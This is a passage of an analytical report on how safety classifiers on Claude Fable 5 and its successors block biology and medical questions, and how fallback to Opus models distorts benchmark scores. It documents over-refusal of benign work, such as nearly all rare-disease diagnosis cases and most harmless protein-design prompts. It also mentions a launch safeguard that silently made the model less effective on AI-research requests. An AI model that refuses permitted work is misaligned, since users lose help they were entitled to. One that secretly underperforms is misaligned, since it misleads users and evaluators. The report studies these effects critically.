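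This also helps interpret the probe's figure for college medicine. The two examples the testers quote from that subject, on phosphocreatine and the chemical senses, are both basic science. A rate of 53% on 15 such questions is only just compatible with a true rate of 30%. The MedQA figure is the better estimate for medical basic science because it comes from about 45 times as many questions.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Refused by Fable 5 |
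|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exam questions with clinical images | 32 of 400 (8.0%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) |
| MedQA | Licensing exam questions | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about a research abstract | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) |
| PathVQA | Questions about images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 (41.5%) |
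| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases from symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) |

RareBench is an exception to the pattern. Each item lists symptoms, and the model has to name the ten most likely diagnoses. This is clinical work, but Fable 5 refused almost all of it, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues suspected that their prompt, which described the model as a decision-support system for a specialist, was causing the refusals. They sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a plainer request, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

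The kind of disease mattered more. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases in the part of the benchmark where the researchers found mostly inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria. In another part, it refused 48.8%, and the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults, such as lupus. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original prompt, but they must come from the plainer one. Across all four parts, the rates correspond to 1,011 refusals among 1,115 cases, which matches the second run exactly. The original prompt let through only seven cases, too few for any part to have a rate near 50%.

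Nobody has explained why the classifier treats a child's metabolic disorder as more dangerous than lupus. One guess is that metabolic disorders involve enzymes and toxic by-products, which might trigger a classifier trained to flag biochemistry. Neither the length of the symptom list nor any mention of early death accounted for the refusals. The classifier was also not fully consistent. Of three Marfan syndrome cases from the same source, two got an answer and one did not.

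### The August update

Anthropic replaced the biology classifier on 6 August 2026 and announced the change in a post dated 7 August. The company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that, in its own testing, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

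Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and on biology education. It also expected health professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. The new classifier still sends questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. The announcement gives no separate figure for chemistry, so it is unclear whether a question on the Gibbs phase rule now passes the classifier.

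The change also reached platforms at different times, starting with Anthropic's own apps and developer platform. A version of Anthropic's help page from after the September release of Fable 5.1 still lists the services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "to follow". Someone who tested Fable 5 through one of those services in late August may therefore have encountered the launch classifier, so a published block rate for this model needs to include the test date and platform.

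### Why a fall in fallbacks is not a false-positive rate

Fallbacks include correct blocks as well as wrongful ones, so an 85% fall in fallbacks is not necessarily an 85% fall in mistakes. Suppose Anthropic ran the same requests through both classifiers, and biology fallbacks fell by 85%, from 1,000 with the old one to 150 with the new one. Suppose also that 100 of the original 1,000 were dual-use requests that Anthropic wants to block. If the new classifier still blocks all 100, wrongful fallbacks have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it blocks only 60, wrongful fallbacks have fallen to 90, or by 90%, and 40 dual-use requests get through.

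Calculating a false-positive rate in either case requires a count of the harmless biology requests that the classifier let through. In the first case, the rate fell from 95% to about 5% if there were 950 harmless biology requests in total, or from 30% to under 2% if there were 3,000.

If Anthropic compared the launch classifier with the new one on the same requests, and the new one still catches nearly everything the company wants to block, then the 85% figure means that such requests made up at most about 15% of the original biology fallbacks. Anthropic is now content to let Fable 5 answer the other 85% or more, so by the company's own later standard, the great majority of biology blocks at launch were wrongful.

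Anthropic measured the 85% fall on its own products, where people ask about their symptoms more often than about messenger RNA, so the figure may not apply to the MMLU probe. If it did, about five of the 45 coursework questions would be blocked instead of 32. The rate on exam questions could have fallen further, since Anthropic deliberately allowed educational biology, while the rate on virology questions may have hardly changed. Sending the same 120 questions again would be quick and would answer much of this. No independent group appears to have published a repeat of either the probe or the medical tests since the update.

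Users' reactions are weak evidence. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". A single complaint shows at most that some blocks remained, as Anthropic had said they would.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Anthropic claimed fewer false positives only for cybersecurity. For biology, it offered an access programme for scientists. Anthropic next reported an improvement on biology with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat app, Claude Code and its office tool Cowork. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

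If Fable 5.1 blocked biology about as often as the updated Fable 5, the two reductions together would leave roughly 9% of the launch level (0.15 × 0.6). This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different mixes of requests. Both figures come from Anthropic and include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic warns on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that an Opus model will answer many biology queries. An evaluator who sends a biology exam to Fable 5.2 should have far fewer questions blocked than one who tried in July, but nobody outside Anthropic has published a count.

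## How blocked questions changed Claude Fable 5's benchmark scores

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored either 93% or 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, a company that ranks models on public and private benchmarks, reports the higher score in *Claude Fable 5* (2026). According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published the lower score, which treats every question blocked by Anthropic's classifiers as a failure. Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA with the higher score and 94th with the lower one.

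### The scores an evaluator can report

Suppose the classifiers block a share *b* of a benchmark's questions, and Fable 5 answers the rest with accuracy *m*. If fallback is on, a second model (Claude Opus 4.8 in the June tests) answers the blocked questions with accuracy *f*. The evaluator can then report any of these:

- the *strict score*, (1 − *b*)*m*, which counts every blocked question as wrong;
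- the *fallback-assisted score*, (1 − *b*)*m* + *bf*, which adds the second model's correct answers;
- the *answered-only score*, *m*, which leaves the blocked questions out of the test.

None of these is the score of the unfiltered model, meaning Fable 5 without its classifiers. That score is (1 − *b*)*m* + *bu*, where *u* is the accuracy Fable 5 would have had on the blocked questions. Outsiders can't measure *u*, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so

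strict score ≤ unfiltered score ≤ strict score + *b*.

This range narrows a good deal if we also assume that Fable 5 would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions. Then *u* ≥ *f*, and the unfiltered score can't be lower than the assisted one. This assumption is likely to hold for the stronger of two models from one company, though it could fail on a small or unusual set of questions.

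All of this assumes that the evaluator can see every intervention, but one safeguard was invisible at launch. The software developer Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic's system card described a safeguard that would, without telling the user, make Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologized within days and promised to make the safeguard visible. If it affected any benchmark tasks in that first week, it lowered the scores without adding to the count of fallbacks.

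### Working backwards from the GPQA scores

The assisted GPQA score minus the strict score is *bf*, the share of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then got right. This is 93.18 − 55.56, or about 37.6%. The classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of the test, because *bf* doesn't include blocked questions that Opus got wrong.

The strict score also sets an upper limit on the share of questions blocked. Fable 5 itself answered 55.56% of all the questions correctly, so the classifiers blocked at most the remaining 44.44%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so between about 75 and 88 were blocked. The table shows the calculations for both limits and for an illustrative value of 40%.

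| Share blocked (*b*) | Fable 5 on answered questions (*m*) | Opus 4.8 on blocked questions (*f*) | Highest possible unfiltered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.6% | 89.1% | 100% | 93.2% |
| 40% | 92.6% | 94% | 95.6% |
| 44.4% | 100% | 84.7% | 100% |

With 40% of questions blocked and no further assumptions, Fable 5's unfiltered score could be anywhere from 55.6% to 95.6%, which is too wide a range to be much use. If Fable 5 is at least as good as Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions, the range narrows to 93.2–95.6%. The fallback-assisted score is then quite a good estimate of the unfiltered score, because Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the blocked questions correctly, leaving Fable 5 little room to do better.

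This calculation doesn't depend on whether the blocks were false positives, because a correct block lowers the strict score as much as a wrongful one.

### Why the overall averages hardly moved

Vals AI also combines results into the Vals Index, on which Fable 5 scored 75.15% with fallback. Counting blocked tasks as failures lowered the model's score on one test by 38 points, but lowered its index score only to 74.92%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

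GPQA was probably not in the index. If the index is a weighted average, GPQA's 37.6-point drop means it can't have had more than about 0.6% of the weight, or the total would have fallen further. As one of ten equal components, it would have lowered the average by 3.8 points. Vals AI reports that fallback mainly affected GPQA, Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MMMU, which has questions with images.

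The Vals Index is still informative for its own purpose. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by roughly 5 points, and it leads under either scoring rule. But a biology department that chose a model by the index would not learn from it how often Fable 5 would block the department's questions.

Vals AI says only that the refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions was high. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Vals AI's figure as nearly 100% for both subjects. The anonymous MMLU probe had a similar result for biology, where the classifier blocked all 15 school questions, but not for computer security, where it blocked none of the 15. The most likely explanation is that Vals AI's security questions were mostly practical tasks, which resemble an attack more than textbook questions do.

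Fable 5's first-place score on MMLU Pro, 91.50%, also includes fallback answers from Opus 4.8. If, for example, the classifiers had blocked an eighth of the questions and Opus 4.8 had answered nine in ten of those correctly, the strict score, which counts blocked questions as wrong, would be about 80%.

An average can also hide a loss concentrated in one part of a benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports June results for the company's own software-engineering test. Mercor reran the test after Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, and the overall score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in the half of the test that involves debugging from the logs and measurements of running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score on the other half, which covers integration, fell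 by two points.

On APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, Fable 5 solved 243 of 480 tasks after its return, down from 246 before. Mercor attributes the model's lower score on the software test to the added safeguards. That is plausible because the APEX-Agents score hardly changed, but comparing totals can't show how many tasks the classifier blocked.

### First place on the Intelligence Index

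Before Fable 5's release, Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that ranks models, tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across the ten benchmarks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, the classifiers blocked 9% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Fable 5 scored 53% with this help, the highest score recorded until then and more than 7 points above Opus 4.8 alone. If Opus got about 46% of the blocked questions right, roughly its score on the whole exam, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Counting the blocked questions as wrong would then lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. Without the classifiers, Fable 5 would score between 53% and 58% if it did at least as well as Opus on the blocked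 questions.

Fable 5's lead in the overall index is less secure. It scored 64.9, which was 3.5 points more than Opus 4.8 and about 5 more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.8 scored its usual 61 or so on the 8% of tasks that fell back, those tasks added about 5 points to Fable 5's score. Without those points, Fable 5 would have scored about 60, behind Opus 4.8 and roughly level with GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because the index is not a simple percentage of correct answers and its ten parts may not count equally. But the fallback points are close enough to the margin that the choice of scoring rule could have decided which model came first.

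### The diverted tasks in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as building a 3D model or analysing medical data, whereas most of the questions so far have a single short answer. An agent works in a virtual computer and produces files, which a program checks against a reference or a set of criteria. The developers released 150 of the 1,490 tasks publicly.

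Fable 5 took this test through Claude Code, which can switch to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task. A diverted task can therefore contain work by both models, and the formulas above fit less neatly. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Safeguards diverted Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given |
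| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which doesn't fit the table. If *d* is the diverted share, the overall pass rate should be 22.8(1 − *d*) + 17.6*d*. Setting this equal to 22.0 gives *d* = 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Rounding in the published rates could move this to 13% or 17%, but not to 35%, which would have given an overall rate of 21.0%.

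The decimals may help identify which figure is wrong. In the first row, 22.8% and 23.8% match 23 and 24 passes out of 101 tasks, and no other total up to 150 produces both percentages. In the last row, 22.0% and 24.0% match 33 and 36 passes out of 150, the number of public tasks. If the evaluators ran each public task once, the classifiers diverted the other 49 tasks, or 33%, which is close to the reported 35%.

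The 17.6% figure doesn't fit this reconstruction, in which Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 passed 10 of the 49 diverted tasks, or 20.4%. The figure may describe a slightly different group, such as tasks that Opus finished by itself. The reconstruction relies on rounded percentages, and only the evaluators' own task counts could confirm it.

The strict score depends on how many tasks were diverted. With 33% diverted, Fable 5 alone passed 23 of 150 tasks, or 15.3%, slightly below the article's 15.8% for Opus 4.8. With 15% diverted, the strict score would be about 19%, clearly above Opus. At either rate, GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 both on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and on the whole test. If the reconstruction is right, those leads are one task and three tasks, so they could easily be due to chance.

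### When the blocked questions are different

The answered-only score looks like the obvious way to measure ability, since it leaves out the questions that the model never got to answer. But the classifiers don't choose questions at random. Subtracting the unfiltered score from the answered-only score gives

*m* − [(1 − *b*)*m* + *bu*] = *b*(*m* − *u*).

Fable 5's score on only the questions it answered is too high if the blocked questions are harder for it than the others, and too low if they are easier. With 40% of the questions blocked, a 10-point difference between its scores on the two groups produces an error of 4 points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

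Okonkwo and colleagues rely on this score to claim that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model they tested on biomedical questions. They also publish the strict scores, so readers can check the claim.

| Benchmark | Fable 5, strict | Fable 5, answered-only | Opus 4.8, all questions | GPT-5, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
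| MedXpertQA, text | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% | 54.6% |

The answered-only column covers a different set of questions from the two columns to its right. On MedQA, Fable 5 answered 1,051 questions and got 96.6% of them right, while GPT-5 got 96.0% of all 1,273 right. A fair comparison would use GPT-5's accuracy on the same 1,051 questions.

In the published counts, Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. The other three models all got the same 215 of those 258 questions right, including at least 179 (215 − 36) that Fable 5 refused. GPT-5 answered about 1,222 questions correctly in total, including between 179 and 222 that Fable 5 refused, so it scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the questions that Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on those questions, which could be better or worse than GPT-5's score, so the MedQA result doesn't support the claim.

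Okonkwo and colleagues' other main point is that Fable 5's low strict score on MedQA did not reflect a lack of medical knowledge, and the evidence supports this. At least four in five of the refused questions were answered correctly by all three other models, and there is little reason to think Fable 5 would have got them wrong.

The case for Fable 5 is strongest on MedXpertQA. Fable 5's strict score is already higher than the other models' scores, and the unfiltered model could not score lower than that, so its lead does not depend on how hard the refused questions were.

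Fable 5 refused nearly every case on RareBench, so neither its strict score nor its score on answered cases is worth much. Its strict score was 0.36%, which matches 4 correct first diagnoses out of all 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues describe the 0.36% as accuracy on the six cases it answered, but that would be 67% (4 of 6). With a plainer prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of the refused cases and got 39% right on the first guess, compared with 21% to 28% for the other models on the whole benchmark. The researchers warn that these 104 cases are not a representative sample.

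Even a small share of blocked tasks can reverse a close comparison. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 points to 92.0. The company discloses that it left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus finished. If those tasks count as zero for Fable 5, its average over all 943 falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 then leads unless it averaged less than about 32 points on those 26 tasks, which is unlikely for work it finished.

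### Which score a leaderboard should lead with

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls the two approaches "pure" and "practical". A pure evaluation is meant to exclude Opus 4.8 from the result, while a practical one counts whatever the user would receive, including fallback answers.

The argument for leading with the fallback-assisted score is that people can buy this combination. A developer who has turned fallback on gets the right answer to 93% of GPQA questions, and Fable 5's rank of 94th would badly mislead her. The assisted score is also less sensitive to changes in the classifier. Anthropic's August update to the biology safeguards probably made a strict GPQA score from June obsolete. The assisted score should have changed much less, since the update only affected which of two strong models answered.

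However, the assisted score credits Fable 5 with another model's work. If the classifier blocked every question, Fable 5's assisted score would be Opus 4.8's. Fable 5.1 came fairly close to this on SRE Bench, a benchmark for site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), fallback models (Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% when tasks with fallback counted as failures.

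Those percentages correspond to 60 and 28 passes. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone, an answered-only score of 42%. With fallback, 32 of 195 tasks succeeded (16%). Either the blocked tasks were harder, the fallback models were worse at them, or changing models partway hurt performance. The unfiltered score could in principle be as high as 85%, so the assisted score is a poor guide here to what Fable 5.1 can do.

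The strict score measures the API's default behavior, with fallback off. It also treats Fable 5 like any other model, since evaluators usually give no credit for a refusal. But it combines how well the model answers questions with how often Anthropic blocks them, which a reader would want to know separately.

The fallback-assisted score is the better headline for a leaderboard that people use to choose a product, as long as the entry names both models and gives the strict score beside it. Publishing both takes almost no extra work, because one run with fallback and a proper log gives the share of questions blocked and all three scores. The answered-only score shouldn't lead any ranking, because a company could raise it by blocking the questions its model tends to get wrong. Someone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs the range for the unfiltered score, even if that range is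 wide.

### How entries are labelled now

Artificial Analysis labelled its June result as Fable 5 with maximum effort and Opus 4.8 as the fallback model, and it has continued to label results this way. A later DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 61 points on a revised version of the index, Fable 5 "with fallback" at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Because Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by only one point, a strict score with no fallback could well have put it third.

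For Fable 5, Vals AI put the explanation in a note under the results and named the benchmarks mainly affected. Its page for Fable 5.1 is more informative because it gives assisted and strict scores for several benchmarks and, for some of them, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, the number of tasks that fell back. When fallback counts as failure, the Vals Index falls from 67.87% to 66.85%, and even Legal Research Bench loses a point. The drop in the index is about four times the drop for Fable 5, although Vals AI had changed the set of benchmarks on its pages in the meantime.

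Evaluators can only publish such details if their software records them. Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute, is widely used to run evaluations. Its documentation page *Fallbacks* warns that a refused task typically scores zero by default and then looks the same as a genuine failure. With fallback on, Inspect records which model produced each response and counts the switches in each task. But Anthropic's API then leaves out the category of the block, so the evaluator needs a second run without fallback to find out whether the biology or the cybersecurity classifier was responsible.

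Fallback through Inspect also works only on Anthropic's API. If the evaluator uses Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service, or sends the questions as a batch, Inspect ignores the fallback setting and prints a warning. An evaluator who misses the warning could publish a strict score labeled as an assisted one.

Other leaderboards have no such labels. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the page for the benchmark's current version, has columns for effort, software, running time and output length but none for fallback, and it doesn't list Fable 5. The page also summarises the company's other leaderboards. On one that tests scientific workflows, Fable 5.1 scores 40.0% and Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. On one that tests software library design, the two models are within 1.5 points. Blocked science tasks might explain the larger gap, but the summary doesn't mention blocks or fallback for either test.

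## Research biology prompts and data-analysis tasks

Working biologists ask for protocols, protein designs and analyses of their own data, and harmless requests of this kind can look much like harmful ones. On three published benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which predates Fable 5, refused 24%, 32% and 75% of benign requests. These figures combine classifier blocks with the model's own refusals, because none of the benchmarks clearly separates the two for Claude.

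### The same task with three targets

*RefusalBench* has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ in the target protein. One task asks the model to design a protein that binds tightly to the target, and to explain how to choose a starting structure, design the binding surface and check that the protein binds nothing else. The benign target is EGFR, a human protein. The borderline target comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use target is a *Staphylococcus aureus* toxin that the US government controls as a select agent because of the danger it poses. If a model answers one version and refuses another, the target is the likely reason.

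A prompt counts as benign if its target is a human protein from Open Targets, a public database of potential drug targets, and has no biosecurity flag. Anyone can check this fixed rule, and it leaves little room for picking convenient cases. However, it doesn't cover what the user wants to do with the target. That seems acceptable for ordinary drug-discovery tasks, but it is a weaker guarantee than having an expert read each prompt.

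The researchers sent every prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |

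Claude Opus 4.5 was level with Opus 4.6, and the other twelve models refused at most 6% of the benign prompts.

Opus 4.7 refused 21 benign prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and it was not more lenient on any prompt. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the added strictness could not increase dual-use refusals. The researchers scored each model with Youden's *J*, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. Opus 4.6 scored 0.667 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787.

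*J* counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers also calculated *J* with 15 deliberately harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 then scores 0.970 and Opus 4.7 still scores 0.234, so Opus 4.7's poor result doesn't depend on how one judges the dual-use prompts.

The four Anthropic models that the researchers tested also refused some kinds of benign task much more often than others. Combined, they refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure, 34% of requests to design a binding protein and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. They refused every request to make a protein more stable, though there were only three such prompts. Before the test, the researchers had ranked the eight kinds of task by how directly someone could act on the answer, and the refusal rates roughly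 follow that ranking. The rank correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88, slightly below the 0.976 given in the paper. An evaluator would therefore lose a much larger share of an enzyme engineering benchmark to refusals than of a structure prediction benchmark, even if every target in both were an ordinary human protein.

### What five runs of one prompt add

The same paper also reports benign refusal rates of 91.7% for Opus 4.7 and 41.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but these come from a side experiment on system prompts that used only 12 of the 47 benign prompts. The smaller set left out scripting and protocol design, where Anthropic's models refused about a quarter of benign requests. It also overrepresented protein stability, where they refused every request, with 2 of the 12 prompts compared with 3 of the full 47. The full-set rates of 76.6% and 32.3% are better estimates.

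The printed confidence intervals are also too narrow. Running 12 prompts five times gives 60 trials, and the paper's interval for Opus 4.7, 82% to 96%, treats them as 60 separate pieces of evidence. With *m* prompts, *k* runs of each and a correlation *r* between runs of the same prompt, the effective number of trials is

*n* = *mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If the runs were unrelated, *n* would be 60. If every run of a prompt gave the same result, *n* would be 12.

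Claude's results varied little between runs of the same prompt. The two percentages match 11 and 5 of the 12 prompts, as they would if all five runs of each prompt agreed. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also gave different outcomes on only six of 703 matched trials, which would be very unlikely if results varied much from run to run.

| Model and prompt set | Benign prompts refused | Printed 95% interval | Interval with one result per prompt |
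|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, 12 prompts | 91.7% | 82–96% | 65–99% |
| Sonnet 4.6, 12 prompts | 41.7% | 30–54% | 19–68% |
| Opus 4.7, 47 prompts | 76.6% | 71–82% | 63–86% |

The increase from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is still clear. If the two versions were equally strict, the chance of all 21 changes going in the same direction would be about one in a million.

### Harmless questions with dangerous words

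In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law. They then generated 600 harmless questions that reuse the alarming terms but are about defence, detection or emergency care. Examples include how an emergency department should triage and isolate patients who may have inhaled anthrax, and how to measure ether in blood for forensic toxicology.

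The main evidence that these questions are benign is how the team generated them. Human annotators inspected all 600, but to check that they were specific, factually correct and not duplicates. Li and colleagues state that the questions comply with the major providers' usage policies, and the published examples appear harmless.

Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of the harmless questions but only 54.5% of the hazardous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also refused more of the harmless questions (26.0%) than of the hazardous ones (18.8%). The harmless questions can't be too ambiguous to classify, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, refused 8.8% of them but 61.2% of the hazardous ones.

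The result for Sonnet 4.6 may partly reflect how the team detected refusals. A program looked for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" and counted any reply without one as an answer. When it found such a phrase, a judge model checked whether the reply still contained useful content. This procedure classified 498 of 500 hand-labelled replies correctly. But a classifier block on Anthropic's API can return no text, and the program would count that empty reply as an answer.

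The paper doesn't mention stop reasons, so the program may have counted some blocks as answers, which could help explain why Sonnet 4.6 appeared to answer nearly half of the hazardous questions. If the program caught every block, the classifier's rate is at most 74.8%. If it missed the empty replies, the 74.8% consists largely of the model's own refusals and is little evidence of how the classifier behaved. The paper also doesn't break down its results by discipline, so it gives no rate for biology alone.

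*BioTIER* has the strongest standard for what is benign. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. The specialists want models to refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from general users and to answer the other 144. The two sets are not matched pairs, and the benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual. Of the 24 themes in the benign set, 10 are deliberately close to the boundary, including virology, biosafety and bioweapons.

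Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the benign prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, whereas most of the 52 models refused under 2%. The two Claude models' wrongful refusals clustered in the themes near the boundary, so their rates on ordinary biology were presumably lower. Across all the prompts, Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This matters for exams, which consist largely of conceptual questions.

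| Benchmark | What makes an item benign | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RefusalBench* | Human target protein with no biosecurity flag | 32.3% | 76.6% |
| *SciHazard* | Alarming terms used for a protective purpose | 74.8% | not tested |
| *BioTIER* | Agreement among specialists | 23.7% | 21.3% |

Which of the two models refuses more depends on the benchmark. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign protein-design prompts as Sonnet 4.6, but slightly fewer of the specialists' prompts. Most of the requests that Opus 4.7 newly refused were for designing binding proteins, entirely new proteins or amino-acid sequences. A mostly conceptual set of benign prompts would contain few such requests.

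### Classifier blocks or model refusals?

The evidence in *RefusalBench* suggests that classifiers caused the Anthropic refusals. Every Anthropic refusal on the 15 deliberately harmful prompts came back as filtered content instead of a written reply, as did the vast majority in the side experiment on system prompts. The paper doesn't give the split between filtered and written refusals for the full benign set.

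The paper reports that 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals carry the reason "safety policy", which the researchers take as a sign that Anthropic applies a few standard refusal templates. But their scoring rules automatically assign that reason to any reply stopped by a provider's filter. If nearly all of Anthropic's refusals were filtered replies, the figure would be close to 100% whatever criteria the filter used.

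The side experiment is better evidence. One of its system prompts instructed the model to refuse anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. With this instruction, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 87% of the 36 prompts (12 tasks in three versions), up from almost none. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the benign prompts with or without it, as would be expected if the refusals came from a separate classifier that doesn't follow the model's instructions.

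The rates of 76.6% and 32.3% are therefore probably close to the classifiers' own rates on these prompts, but they are upper limits because Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason for classifier blocks and model refusals.

*BioTIER* checked the API's stop reason first and used three judge models only for replies without a relevant code. It also counted an empty reply with no visible reasoning as a refusal, so the test would not have missed silent blocks. The rates of 23.7% and 21.3% are again upper limits for the classifier.

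The stop reasons were more informative for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team tested in May 2026 and again on 2 July. In May, none of its refusals came from the API, and in July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google added or switched on a filter in between. The share of harmful prompts that Gemini refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on benign prompts changed by no more than about two points. A provider can evidently add a biology filter without blocking many benign questions, at least if it accepts missing about a quarter of the harmful ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the harmful prompts, so the two companies made different trade-offs.

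### Refusals that depend on the sequence

*BioFirewall* removed most of the natural language from its test items and asked five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous. The set had 100 benign controls and 100 stand-ins for toxins, used to avoid handling sequences of real agents of concern.

Whether a model gave a verdict depended heavily on the kind of sequence. The researchers conclude that accuracy on the answered items does not measure how well a model screens sequences. Fable 5's medical exam scores that count only answered questions have the same problem.

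The researchers recorded refusals separately from missing calls and technical failures, which keeps network errors from being mistaken for blocks. They had no separate category for classifier blocks, so this test's refusal rate is also an upper limit on the classifier's block rate. They made each call only once and warn that the same query doesn't always get the same verdict.

### Fable 5.1 on data-analysis tasks

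These results for Claude come from single requests, but LatchBio, which sells software for analysing biological data, tested Fable 5.1 as an agent that runs commands and opens files. The company published results from 10,552 runs on the day Anthropic released the model in September 2026.

Fable 5.1 refused all of the company's long multi-stage tasks and nearly all of its biosecurity and therapeutics tasks. On TxBench-PP, one of the therapeutics benchmarks, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. These tests took place after Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier.

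Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how a virus escapes immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics. It also refused some analyses of the human genome, including how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug. It seldom refused to write analysis code or choose a statistical test, and it never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. It would count the genetic differences between a sample and a reference genome, but it might refuse to interpret them.

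LatchBio doesn't say how it decided which tasks were benign, or whether it used stop reasons to separate classifier blocks from model refusals. Its percentages are therefore flag rates that may include some model refusals, which makes them upper limits for the classifier. The mouse and zebrafish results suggest that the safeguards react to human and pathogen data in particular, since the statistical work is often much the same for any species.

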